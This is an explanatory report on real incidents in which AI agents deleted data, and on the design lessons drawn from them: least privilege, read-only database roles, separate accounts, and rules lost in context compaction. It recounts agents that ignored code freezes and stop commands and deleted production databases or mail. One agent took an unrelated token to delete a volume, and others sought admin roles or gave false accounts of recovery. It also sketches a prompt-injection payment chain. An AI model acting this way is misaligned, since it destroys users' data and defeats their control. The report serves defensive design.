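# AI agents that delete data or obey hidden instructions: the incidents and their design lessons

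## How an agent acts on files, databases and mail

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's output can change files, databases, mail or other systems. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's agent Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. He recovered everything from Dropbox's version history. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports the incident based on his posts and a screenshot.

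A chatbot with no tools could not have done this, because it can only reply. The most detailed public descriptions of how an agent gets from a request to a deletion are about coding assistants, agents that read and write code and run commands in a developer's editor, terminal or build system. Examples include OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. An agent that handles mail or spreadsheets uses different tools but runs much the same loop.

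### The loop

The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt, the text the model works from. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the contents of Codex's prompt: general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on file and network permissions, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder, and finally the request. Each message has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. System messages rank highest, followed by developer, user and assistant messages.

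The model then returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, a structured request for the harness to carry out. For Codex's shell tool, the request contains a command, a working directory and a time limit. The call affects no files until the harness runs it. The harness may first compare the call with a list of rules, pass it to a second model for review, or show the user an approval prompt, where they can allow the action before it runs. It may also run the call without any of these checks.

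After the command runs, the harness appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Anthropic's *Agent loop* gives an example in which the model requests a test run, gets back three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, and reruns the tests. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. If a person or a rule denies a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of the output, and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

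A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and their text accumulates in the conversation. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. Near that limit, the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that compaction can lose detailed instructions from early in a conversation, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a project file that the harness loads separately.

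Users can also add their own tools, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox, an environment whose operating system or network rules limit what a program can reach, but Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits, so a mailbox that a developer connects to a "sandboxed" agent may be outside the sandbox.

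### Where the authority sits

The model produces only text. What that text can do depends on a credential, which proves the right to use a system. Often the credential is a token, a string that software sends with each request. Every credential has a scope, the set of operations and resources that it permits. When a database server receives a command to delete records, it deletes them if the credential is valid and its scope permits the deletion. The server has no access to the conversation, so it treats the command the same way whether it came from the user's request, a bad guess by the model or a sentence on a web page.

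On a developer's own machine, the agent often has the developer's credentials. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command that the user could run from the terminal. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes the same arrangement for skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that extend an agent. Many frameworks run skills directly in the user's local environment, where they can read environment variables (settings that programs inherit when they start) and the files in which developers keep their keys. The security literature calls this ambient authority, meaning that the program can use whatever the process around it can use, rather than being given a particular key for a particular job. Commands that the agent launches also inherit the keys because, according to *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), the harness removed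 nothing from the environment before launching them.

The classic account of this problem is Norm Hardy's 1988 description of the "confused deputy", a privileged program that "serves two masters and carries some authority from each" and cannot keep the two apart. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* identifies a coding agent's two masters as the person who installed it and whatever outside document or tool description it last retrieved.

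*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term for a related case in which the user is the one who lacks permission. Let $R$ be the set of pairs (party, resource) for which access is allowed. A confused deputy occurs when an agent reaches a resource for a user although

$$(\text{user}, \text{resource}) \notin R \quad\text{and}\quad (\text{agent}, \text{resource}) \in R.$$

In the paper's example, an employee types "show me all employee salaries". The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it also performs administrative tasks there. If the agent runs the query under its own permissions, the employee gets the salaries without anyone breaking a password or tricking the model with hidden text.

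Least privilege means giving a user or program only the permissions its task needs. Blast radius is everything that one mistaken or hostile action can damage. An agent whose token only permits reading a table cannot use that token to empty the table, so narrow permissions keep the blast radius small even if the model doesn't improve. OpenAI's *Permissions* applies least privilege to Codex through named profiles that combine file and network rules. Under a read-only profile, the agent can inspect a project but not edit it.

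### "Fix the failing login test"

Suppose a developer types those five words. The request leaves open whether the agent may change the test as well as the program, and whether it may touch a database at all, so the model has to infer both.

A coding agent will probably begin with a shell command that runs the tests. Test suites often create and clear database tables, and they find the database through a setting in the environment. If that setting points to production (the live system that customers use) instead of staging (a copy for testing changes), running the tests can wipe live data. The command would look harmless to anyone who had to approve it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out a further weakness of approval, which is that the files behind a command can change after a person approves it and before it runs.

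The agent then reads files, such as the login code, the test and perhaps a configuration file. Reading leaves the disk unchanged but adds the files' contents to the prompt. A configuration file may bring a database password into the context window, and a comment in somebody else's library may contain a sentence written for AI agents to find. A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. It is indirect when the text is in material that the agent reads during its task.

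The agent then edits a file. The simplest way to make a failing test pass is to weaken the test, but a weakened login test could pass even if the code lets anyone in. Edits are the easiest step to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic says these copies do not help with databases, outside services or deployments.

Suppose the test still fails because of a stale record for the test account, and the agent uses the password it found to connect to the database and delete the record. This is safe only if the address belongs to the staging database and the command selects only that record. In SQL, the usual language for database commands, a deletion without a condition removes every row in the table. The password's permissions determine whether such a mistake can affect customer tables. The team may also have declared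 a code freeze, a period when changes to code or live systems are forbidden. If the freeze is stated only in the prompt, the database server never receives it and still accepts a valid password.

At the end, the developer reads a message such as "Fixed the login bug, all tests pass". The turn ends because the model has produced a message without a tool call, whether or not that message is accurate.

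### Mistaken actions and planted ones

An agent can harm data in two ways. It can make a mistake, such as misreading a request, choosing the wrong folder or guessing wrong about which database is live. It can also follow instructions that someone else planted where it would read them.

In an engineering post on its permission system, Anthropic divides the causes more finely, into overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and misalignment, in which a model pursues a goal of its own. The company wrote that it was not then seeing such misalignment in practice. Overeager behaviour belongs with the mistakes, though the agent may act competently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two cases from inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the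 other, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped both attempts. Neither case involved an attacker, and both actions served the task the user had set.

A planted action can start from an equally ordinary request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) works through a hypothetical case with mail:

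1. A user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent opens a message from a stranger, and the message contains text that calls for a payment.
3. The agent passes the matter to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the restriction that this was a read-only job.
4. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays.

The last service in the chain can authenticate the caller but has no way to detect that a stranger's email caused the request, or that the user had authorised only a summary. The restriction to a summary was lost at the third step, when one agent handed the work to another.

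An attacker may also use planted text to steal the credential itself. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists token theft as a separate threat, in which an attacker gets a token out of an agent or a tool and uses it from somewhere else. The attacker then no longer needs the agent, so checks on the agent's later actions won't stop the attacker from using the token.

An agent's mistake and a hidden instruction can leave identical traces on the receiving server, a valid token and a permitted operation. Blocking the action works against both, as Anthropic observes, and so does a narrow scope. Other defences help with only one. A clear label on the production database makes a wrong guess less likely, but it doesn't stop an attacker who names the right database. Keeping strangers' text away from an agent with write access would not have prevented a mistyped folder name.

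### What current products allow by default

Until recently, the usual safeguard in Claude Code was asking the user to approve actions. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic switched new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans to auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. One reason was that, by Anthropic's count, users approved 97% of permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode is now the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

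Auto mode applies the user's explicit rules first. It then allows most reading, and most editing inside the working folder, without review, and sends nearly everything else to a classifier. By default the classifier blocks production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It also blocks deleting or disabling a test that guards a login. It lets the agent install the project's declared dependencies, and read a file of keys and send each key to the service it belongs to.

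That last permission matters for the login test because connecting to a database with a password from the project's own configuration could look like routine work. The classifier would have to determine from the command whether the deletion was dangerous. Claude Code removes the results of earlier tool calls from its own requests to the classifier, so that hostile text in a file cannot directly influence the decision. This also removes the contents of the configuration file, so if the command refers to the database only through a variable, the classifier may have little information to distinguish staging from production. Anthropic cautions that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

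As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described how the operating system restricts the commands Codex runs on a user's machine. By default, these commands have no network access and can write only in the current workspace and temporary folders. Codex must get approval to go further. It recommends read-only access for folders without version control, where a bad edit would be harder to reverse. Under the defaults, the agent in the login example could not reach a remote database until somebody approved the connection, though it could still ruin a database file stored in the workspace. Codex's cloud version also removes the secrets configured for an environment before the agent starts work.

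Codex applies a different rule to connected apps and MCP tools. A destructive call always requires approval if the tool is labeled as destructive, so this protection depends on the tool's author labeling it accurately.

Cortex Code, an agent from the data company Snowflake that works on databases, has two approval settings for each chat. Under Default Approvals, the agent asks for confirmation before certain actions. According to Snowflake's *Permission modes*, under Bypass Approvals the agent runs SQL, edits files and uses the terminal without waiting for the user's consent, so it can make destructive changes without asking.

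## Code freezes and safety rules given as instructions

Replit is a browser-based service where people describe an app in ordinary language and a coding agent builds it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community and events business for software entrepreneurs, was testing it and posting daily about the trial. He repeatedly told the agent to stop making changes, but it deleted his production database.

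### The Replit deletion

Most of what is known comes from Lemkin's own posts, which The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) puts in order. On 12 July he was enthusiastic. By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in charges beyond his subscription and called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. On 18 July, in a post headed "Vibe Coding Day 9", he complained that Replit was "constantly ignoring code freezes" and wrote that it had deleted the database at the end of the previous day. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* preserves the text of that post. Tom's Hardware dates his discovery of the loss to day nine, so the deletion probably happened late on day eight.

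SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. The same figures appear in a message from the agent, reproduced in Bytebase's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, so they may be the agent's count rather than an independent one.

The exact instructions are also uncertain. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters against changes during the freeze. The Register quotes the phrase "eleven times in ALL CAPS" from a video in which Lemkin also described a database of fictional people the agent had made up, so some of the warnings may have been about the invented data. Screenshots show the agent admitting that it had disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). The Stack pointed out that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and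 questioned whether "production" was the right word for a quickly built trial project.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable (Fortune, 2025).

His wording also indicates how the agent was able to delete the data. At the time, Replit gave each app a single database for both development and live use, and SaaStr admits that nobody on its side had realised this. The agent's ordinary development access therefore included the customer data. The agent later attributed the deletion to panic over empty query results and wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He restored it with Replit's rollback feature and carried on.

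On 20 July he tried again to impose a freeze, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds. He also found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database.

### What Replit shipped

Within days Masad announced three fixes: separate development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code. The database separation was in beta at first, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

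According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the standard arrangement now lets the agent create and modify tables in the development database but not change the production database. The agent reads live data through a read replica, a continuously updated copy that accepts no changes. In the agent's sessions, the setting that determines which database programs use points to the development one.

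The agent can still affect production indirectly. If it removes a column from the development database, publishing the app removes that column from production too. Replit flags changes that could destroy data, lets the user test them on a copy, and applies them only after the user approves.

Replit's restriction covers the production databases that Replit manages. If a user has stored the password for an outside database, the agent can do whatever that password permits there. Some older apps that were copied from other apps also kept sharing the original's database until Replit shut those shared databases down on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss. Replit's documentation still explains how to check whether an app has an old setup in which development and production share one database.

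Users can roll the development database back to any saved checkpoint. Since 4 September 2026, they can also turn on daily production backups, according to Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

The planning-only mode became Plan mode, which Replit's *Plan mode* describes as a toggle that lets users ask questions and draw up task lists without modifying the project's code or data. Until a fix described in Replit's *April 3, 2026* (2026), switching it on after the first message did nothing and produced no warning, so a user could believe the agent was only planning when it could still build.

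Replit says on another documentation page that users don't need a separate mode for planning. They can ask for a plan in plain language, and should say explicitly if they don't want the agent to implement it. A user who follows that advice is again relying on a chat message to keep the agent from making changes.

SaaStr doubted from the start that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. The database separation comes closer to enforcing one, because it protects the live data even while the agent is building.

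### What happens to a freeze typed into a chat

A code freeze typed into a chat becomes a user message in the prompt, where other text, including the user's later requests, may conflict with it. If a user types "no more changes" and an hour later asks why the signup page is blank, the model has to infer whether the user now wants a repair. The freeze doesn't change what the agent's credential allows it to do.

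The freeze can also disappear from the prompt when the conversation is compacted into a summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model for the rest of the session. A rule stays in the prompt only if the summary includes it or the harness reloads it from another source.

It is unknown whether compaction contributed to Lemkin's case, but Replit's agent does compress its memory. It used to stop for 30 seconds or more to do this and display a message, until Replit moved the process into the background in February 2026 (Replit, 2026). The pause was a nuisance, but users could take it as a cue to repeat any standing rules.

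### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, compaction became widely known as a cause of lost instructions. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had connected OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini, to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting her mail.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and described her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, told it to stop, and then typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with a comment about trashing everything in the inbox older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

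OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted "hundreds" of emails, but an AI system wrote that summary, and the posts Willison reproduced give no number.

Yue explained that the same approach had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process. When another user suggested that instructions telling the agent to be proactive might be to blame, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find. She added that she might have missed something and had not figured that part out yet, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She did not post the summary that replaced her instruction.

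Compaction also cannot explain why Yue's later messages failed, because she sent them while the deletions were under way. They may not have reached the model in time. Some harnesses hold a new message until the agent finishes its current turn. Replit, for example, lets users choose whether a message steers the work in progress or waits in a queue. If OpenClaw queued her messages, the agent could have kept deleting without "stop" entering its prompt.

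### How often rules survive a long session

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned Yue's case into an experiment. They ran an agent on the open model gpt-oss-120b and gave it tools to list, read and delete mail. They asked it to suggest deletions and told it not to act until they said so. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), they had the conversation compacted. They then told the agent to carry on, using a scripted message such as "continue", but did not authorise any deletion.

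In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted mail without permission in 30 of them. The compaction summary kept the rule in 25 sessions and lost it in 75. The agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

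These results make Yue's explanation credible, although they cannot show what happened in her inbox. They also show that an agent will often behave acceptably even after losing a rule, so a user may not notice the loss until the agent breaks the rule.

The team then tested 15 hand-written rules across chat, tool use and research tasks, and the summaries kept 17% of them on average. In one set of tool-use conversations, about 90% of the rules survived at 10,000 tokens, but the share fell substantially as the conversations grew. The researchers also tested 126 rules that people had written into real software issue reports, and no summarising method kept more than 28.6% of them.

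Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured the effect of compaction on behaviour across seven models. Each test began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A series of harmless tasks followed, and then a request that broke the rule. If $v$ is the probability that the model breaks the rule, the damage due to compaction is

$$\Delta = v(\text{summary} + \text{request}) - v(\text{full history} + \text{request}).$$

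With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the average violation rate was 30%, ranging from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen edited the summary to remove the rule, GLM-5.1 broke it 60% of the time, and when Chen put the rule back, the rate returned to zero. This is good evidence that the missing rule, rather than the length of the conversation, caused the violations.

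Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit or an approved server region, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Training makes models reluctant to violate those general norms even when no rule is in the context. A code freeze resembles the organisation-specific rules, because coding agents are normally meant to change code.

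Chen set tight limits on the length of the summaries, which probably makes the 30% figure higher than many users would see. In a separate test, violations fell from 28% to 7% when the limit rose from 15 words to 300. Chen also simulated the agents' tool calls.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) comes closer to everyday use. It reports that the task scores of frontier agents, including models with million-token context windows, barely changed when the researchers forced compaction at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. In real coding sessions, however, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. A developer who checks only whether the feature works would see little sign of a problem.

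Agents can also become less reliable at following rules without compaction. Chen cites a 2026 study by Gamage in which agents broke prohibitions more often as the conversation grew, and a 2025 study by Hadeliya and colleagues that found agents' refusals unstable in long contexts. Chen's own test without compaction was only 5,900 tokens long, too short to rule out this problem in a session lasting all day.

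### A freeze that the system enforces

Suppose a company freezes changes over a weekend but wants its agent to go on investigating bugs. Its customer data is in PostgreSQL, a widely used database system that attaches permissions to accounts called roles. An administrator creates a role for the agent:

```sql
CREATE ROLE freeze_agent LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO freeze_agent;
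GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO freeze_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO freeze_agent;
```

`SELECT` is permission to read. The first three lines let the role log in and find the tables, and the fourth lets it read them. Nothing here lets it add, change or delete rows. Now suppose the agent sends `DELETE FROM customers;`. The server checks the role's permissions before it touches any rows, and replies:

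```text
ERROR:  permission denied for table customers
```

The harness adds the error to the prompt, and the customer records are still in the table. The agent may try `DROP TABLE`, which removes a whole table, but that fails too because its database role doesn't own the table. The records survive whether the agent misunderstood the freeze or lost the instruction when its context was compacted.

The agent must not have the role that owns the tables, or belong to it. In PostgreSQL, an owner can always drop its own table. An administrator can take away the owner's permission to delete rows, but the owner can restore it with one command. This mistake is easy to make because small apps often create their tables with the role they use every day, so copying the app's database password into the agent's settings makes the agent an owner. A superuser role is worse, since PostgreSQL skips almost all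 permission checks for it.

A role with only read permission could still delete rows by using a `SELECT` to call a stored clean-up function marked `SECURITY DEFINER`, which runs with its owner's permissions. By default, any role can call a new function, so the administrator needs to check for such functions and withdraw access to them.

A weaker alternative is to leave the agent's permissions alone and make its session read-only:

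```sql
SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

A `DELETE` now fails with an error about a read-only transaction. But PostgreSQL lets any session change this setting. Coding agents normally try another approach after an error, and the agent can send the same line with `off` and try again. The setting helps against a stray command, but it doesn't remove the permission to delete. A read replica like Replit's doesn't have this weakness, because a PostgreSQL replica refuses writes whatever the session's settings are.

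An agent that cannot send `DELETE` itself could still put it in a migration, a script that changes the database's structure or contents and often comes with a new version of an app. The deployment pipeline, the automated process that tests code and puts it live, usually runs migrations with the owner's role. For the weekend, the administrator therefore disables production deployments or requires a named person to approve each one, and makes sure that the agent's account cannot change that setting.

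The administrator also protects the main branch, the version of the code that the pipeline deploys. Code hosts such as GitHub can reject changes sent straight to a protected branch and require another person's review, or lock the branch completely. The agent can keep saving fixes to its own branch, ready for Monday. Its token must not have administrator rights over the repository, because the agent could use them to remove the protection.

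During the freeze, the app keeps its own role with write access so that customers can still place orders. If the agent finds that role's password, it can log in with it and bypass the read-only role.

Yue's rule could also have been enforced by giving the agent read-only access to her mailbox. The agent could then have listed its suggestions but not deleted anything. Yue would have had to delete the messages herself or grant wider access after approving the list.

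### What written rules are still good for

Written rules change what agents do. In Chen's tests, models took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes when their context contained no rule, and in none of 189 episodes when the rule was in full view. If those episodes were independent, the second result would still be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1.6%. That rate may be acceptable for wrongly formatted emails, but it is too high for database deletion, because an agent gets many opportunities to make the mistake. Even if an agent violates the rule only once per thousand opportunities on average, the probability of at least one violation in a thousand opportunities is about 63%.

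Written rules can also cover actions that permissions can't describe. A database role can allow or forbid an agent to update prices, but it can't allow only sensible prices. One of Chen's rules required emails to be in English, and another required status reports to go through a particular channel. A mail credential that permits sending would allow an email that broke either rule. Permissions also can't enforce "don't weaken a test to make it pass", since the agent needs permission to edit tests for legitimate reasons.

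Where a rule is stored strongly affects whether a model follows it. Chen gave three models the same rules through different channels and then compacted the conversation. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user message and by 45 when it was in a memory entry, but did not rise when it was in the system message, which the harness preserved.

People who can't edit the system message need another way to preserve a rule when the conversation is summarized. Wang and colleagues built a tool that extracts rules from the conversation and attaches them to the summary separately, which kept more than 90% of them. Chen had the harness copy each rule back in word for word after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in the main tests. Agents with the copied rule completed 99% of the permitted tasks, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule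 in an ordinary uncompacted conversation, so the reminder did not make them refuse legitimate work.

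## Credentials that allow more than the task needs

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, had given his coding agent written safety rules, as Lemkin had. On 24 April 2026 the agent deleted the company's production database anyway, using a token that Crane had created for managing web domains.

### The PocketOS deletion

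The fullest account is by Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. His agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, and it ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment on Railway, a cloud hosting service, when it ran into a "credential mismatch". Crane doesn't explain what the task was or which credentials failed to match. He writes that the agent, on its own initiative, tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, where a database on Railway stores its data.

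The agent needed a token to do this, so it searched for one. It found Crane's domain token in a file that had nothing to do with the task, and sent Railway a single web request containing this instruction:

```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The request identified the volume by an ID and didn't specify production or staging. The agent sent the token as a "bearer" token, which a server accepts from anyone who presents it. Railway's server accepted the token and ran the deletion without asking for confirmation. Crane says it took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and the agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

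Railway confirmed the core of this account. In the company's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that nobody had told it to delete a database. Crane is the only source for the staging task, the unrelated file and the token's original purpose. News reports such as Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* repeat his description of the token, so they don't confirm it independently. Crane's post includes the command and the agent's later explanation, but no log of the session. Railway recovered the data about two days later, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

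In the version on the blog Daily AI Bites, the agent misapplied a command to "clean up unused resources". If that were so, a more precise command might have prevented the loss, but Crane's post mentions no clean-up command. The blog's second-by-second timeline also starts with an "optimization scan" that isn't in Crane's post. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task.

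### The dispute over the token

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it had unrestricted administrator access. He said that Railway gave no warning when he created this token, and that he would never have stored it if he had known it could delete volumes.

Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered four levels of access and that this token had the broadest, which covered everything in the account. He conceded that the interface didn't make it obvious which level to pick, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

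Railway's earlier documentation supports each side on a different point. According to the January 2026 version of Railway's *Public API Reference*, a project token worked only in one environment of one project, so Crane was wrong that tokens couldn't be limited by environment. But according to the September 2025 version of Railway's *Using the CLI*, a project token allowed all project-level actions in that environment, and the documentation listed no token limited to changing domains.

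Railway's *Public API* still lists the same four levels. The narrowest in some ways is OAuth, which lets a user grant an app limited access through a consent page. According to Railway's *Scopes & User Consent*, the user picks which projects or workspaces (groups of projects, usually belonging to one team) to share. The app receives a role of viewer, member or administrator there, which can't exceed the user's own role.

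The last column of the table is an inference from this documentation, since neither company has reported testing the request with other tokens.

| Credential | What it covers | Would the deletion have reached production? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach, in every workspace | Yes. The agent found a token of this type. |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | Yes, if that workspace contained the production project. |
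| Project token | One environment in one project | A staging token should have failed. A production token would probably have worked, after a change to the request's format. |
| OAuth token | Workspaces or projects that the user selects, with a limited role | A viewer's token should have failed. Any role that may delete production volumes would have allowed it. |

The format has to change because project tokens go in a different header, the part of a web request that carries details such as tokens. The agent's exact command would have failed with any project token, but an agent that read the documentation could have corrected the command.

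Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment. A deletion request takes the volume's ID. The documentation doesn't cover what happens if someone uses a staging token to request deletion of a volume that also has an instance in production.

A custom domain normally points to the live site, so Crane would probably have needed a token for production even if he had chosen carefully. Let $O$ be the set of operations that Railway allows on a project, and $R$ the set of resources that the token covers. A project token then permits every pair in

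$$O \times R.$$

Choosing another environment for a token changes which resources it can reach, but not which operations it can perform on them. A token that can change a production domain can therefore also delete a production volume. A project token would have protected the other projects in Crane's account, but this database would still have been exposed unless Railway also let him restrict the token's operations.

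### The Kiro outage

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, had a similar problem four months earlier. In mid-December 2025, its engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs, according to four people familiar with the matter cited in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026). Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

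Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

In a public statement, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions) and said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same disruption. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration, so the 13-hour figure depends on the newspaper's sources. It also didn't describe what Kiro did. Amazon said the disruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The region was one of AWS's two in mainland China, according to a company statement in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing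 system*.

Amazon and the employees disagree about whether to call this an AI failure, but their accounts of the permissions are consistent. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". If Kiro had the engineer's permissions, as the employees said, it could delete whatever the engineer could.

Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon hasn't said whether the engineer approved this action or had turned the prompts off. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody reviewed the deletion closely.

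The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption involving a different tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

After the December outage, AWS introduced what it called numerous safeguards. It named two of them, staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The peer review restores the check by a second person that the engineers had been able to skip.

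AWS already had finer controls than Crane found at Railway. Its permission system can let an account inspect or restart a resource but not delete it. The engineer's role was still too broad. Fine-grained permissions help only if somebody sets them correctly and rechecks them when a person's job changes.

### Separate accounts and separate identities

A staging environment protects production only if staging credentials don't work in production. At PocketOS, a single token worked in both. Keeping production in a separate account, with its own users and credentials, is safer because production systems then reject every token from the development account. If an agent picks the wrong volume ID or misjudges what an ID refers to, its attempt to delete a production volume still fails.

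On Railway, a team could put production in its own workspace and give the agent a workspace token for the non-production one. This wouldn't protect production if a developer used the same login for both workspaces and left an account token on the agent's machine, because that token covers both. The developer would need a second login for production or would have to keep account tokens off any machine where the agent runs.

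Defaults in developer tools make it more important to keep test and production credentials separate. In the September 2025 version of Railway's command-line tool, a newly linked folder pointed to production unless the user switched environments. The command `railway run` started a local program with the linked project's settings. A developer who used it to run a test suite could therefore have given the tests the address and password of the live database.

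Better models haven't removed the need to separate test access from production access. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

Each agent should have its own user or service account that no person shares. An agent that runs under an engineer's login can use all of the engineer's permissions, including any that an administrator granted years ago and forgot. With a separate account, the administrator can give the agent fewer permissions and revoke its access without locking out the engineer.

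Separate identities also make the logs more useful. Many companies connect programs to a database through a shared service account. As the Cloud Security Alliance points out in an article recommending a security product, such an account does not show whether a person, a script or a language model is using it. After a deletion, an investigator would find only the shared name in the log.

Railway's access groups let an administrator limit a user to certain projects, and Railway applies the restriction in the dashboard, the API, the command-line tool and the MCP server. A team could create a user for its agent, put it in a group that contains only the staging project, and have the agent sign in as that user. This works only if production is a separate project, because a group grants access to whole projects.

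If agents have their own accounts and peer review only requires two different accounts, an engineer can start an agent, let it propose a change and then approve the change alone. The review rule should count the agent and the engineer who started it as one party.

### Tokens for one job

A role usually bundles many permissions. The hosting company Qovery (2026), announcing its own product, explains that a token that can modify an environment can often delete it too. Its new API Policy Tokens permit actions one by one. With such a token, Crane could have allowed only adding and removing domains, and the agent's deletion request would have failed even though the token was valid for production.

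An administrator may not realize that permission to "update" a resource can include permission to delete it. Many cloud systems carry out some updates by creating a new resource and deleting the old one. Kiro's plan to delete and recreate an environment was the same procedure on a larger scale.

A refusal also has to be clear to the software that receives it. When Railway denies a request for lack of permission, it returns HTTP status 200, which normally means success, and lists the denial as an error in the response body. An agent that checked only the status code could wrongly conclude that it had deleted something.

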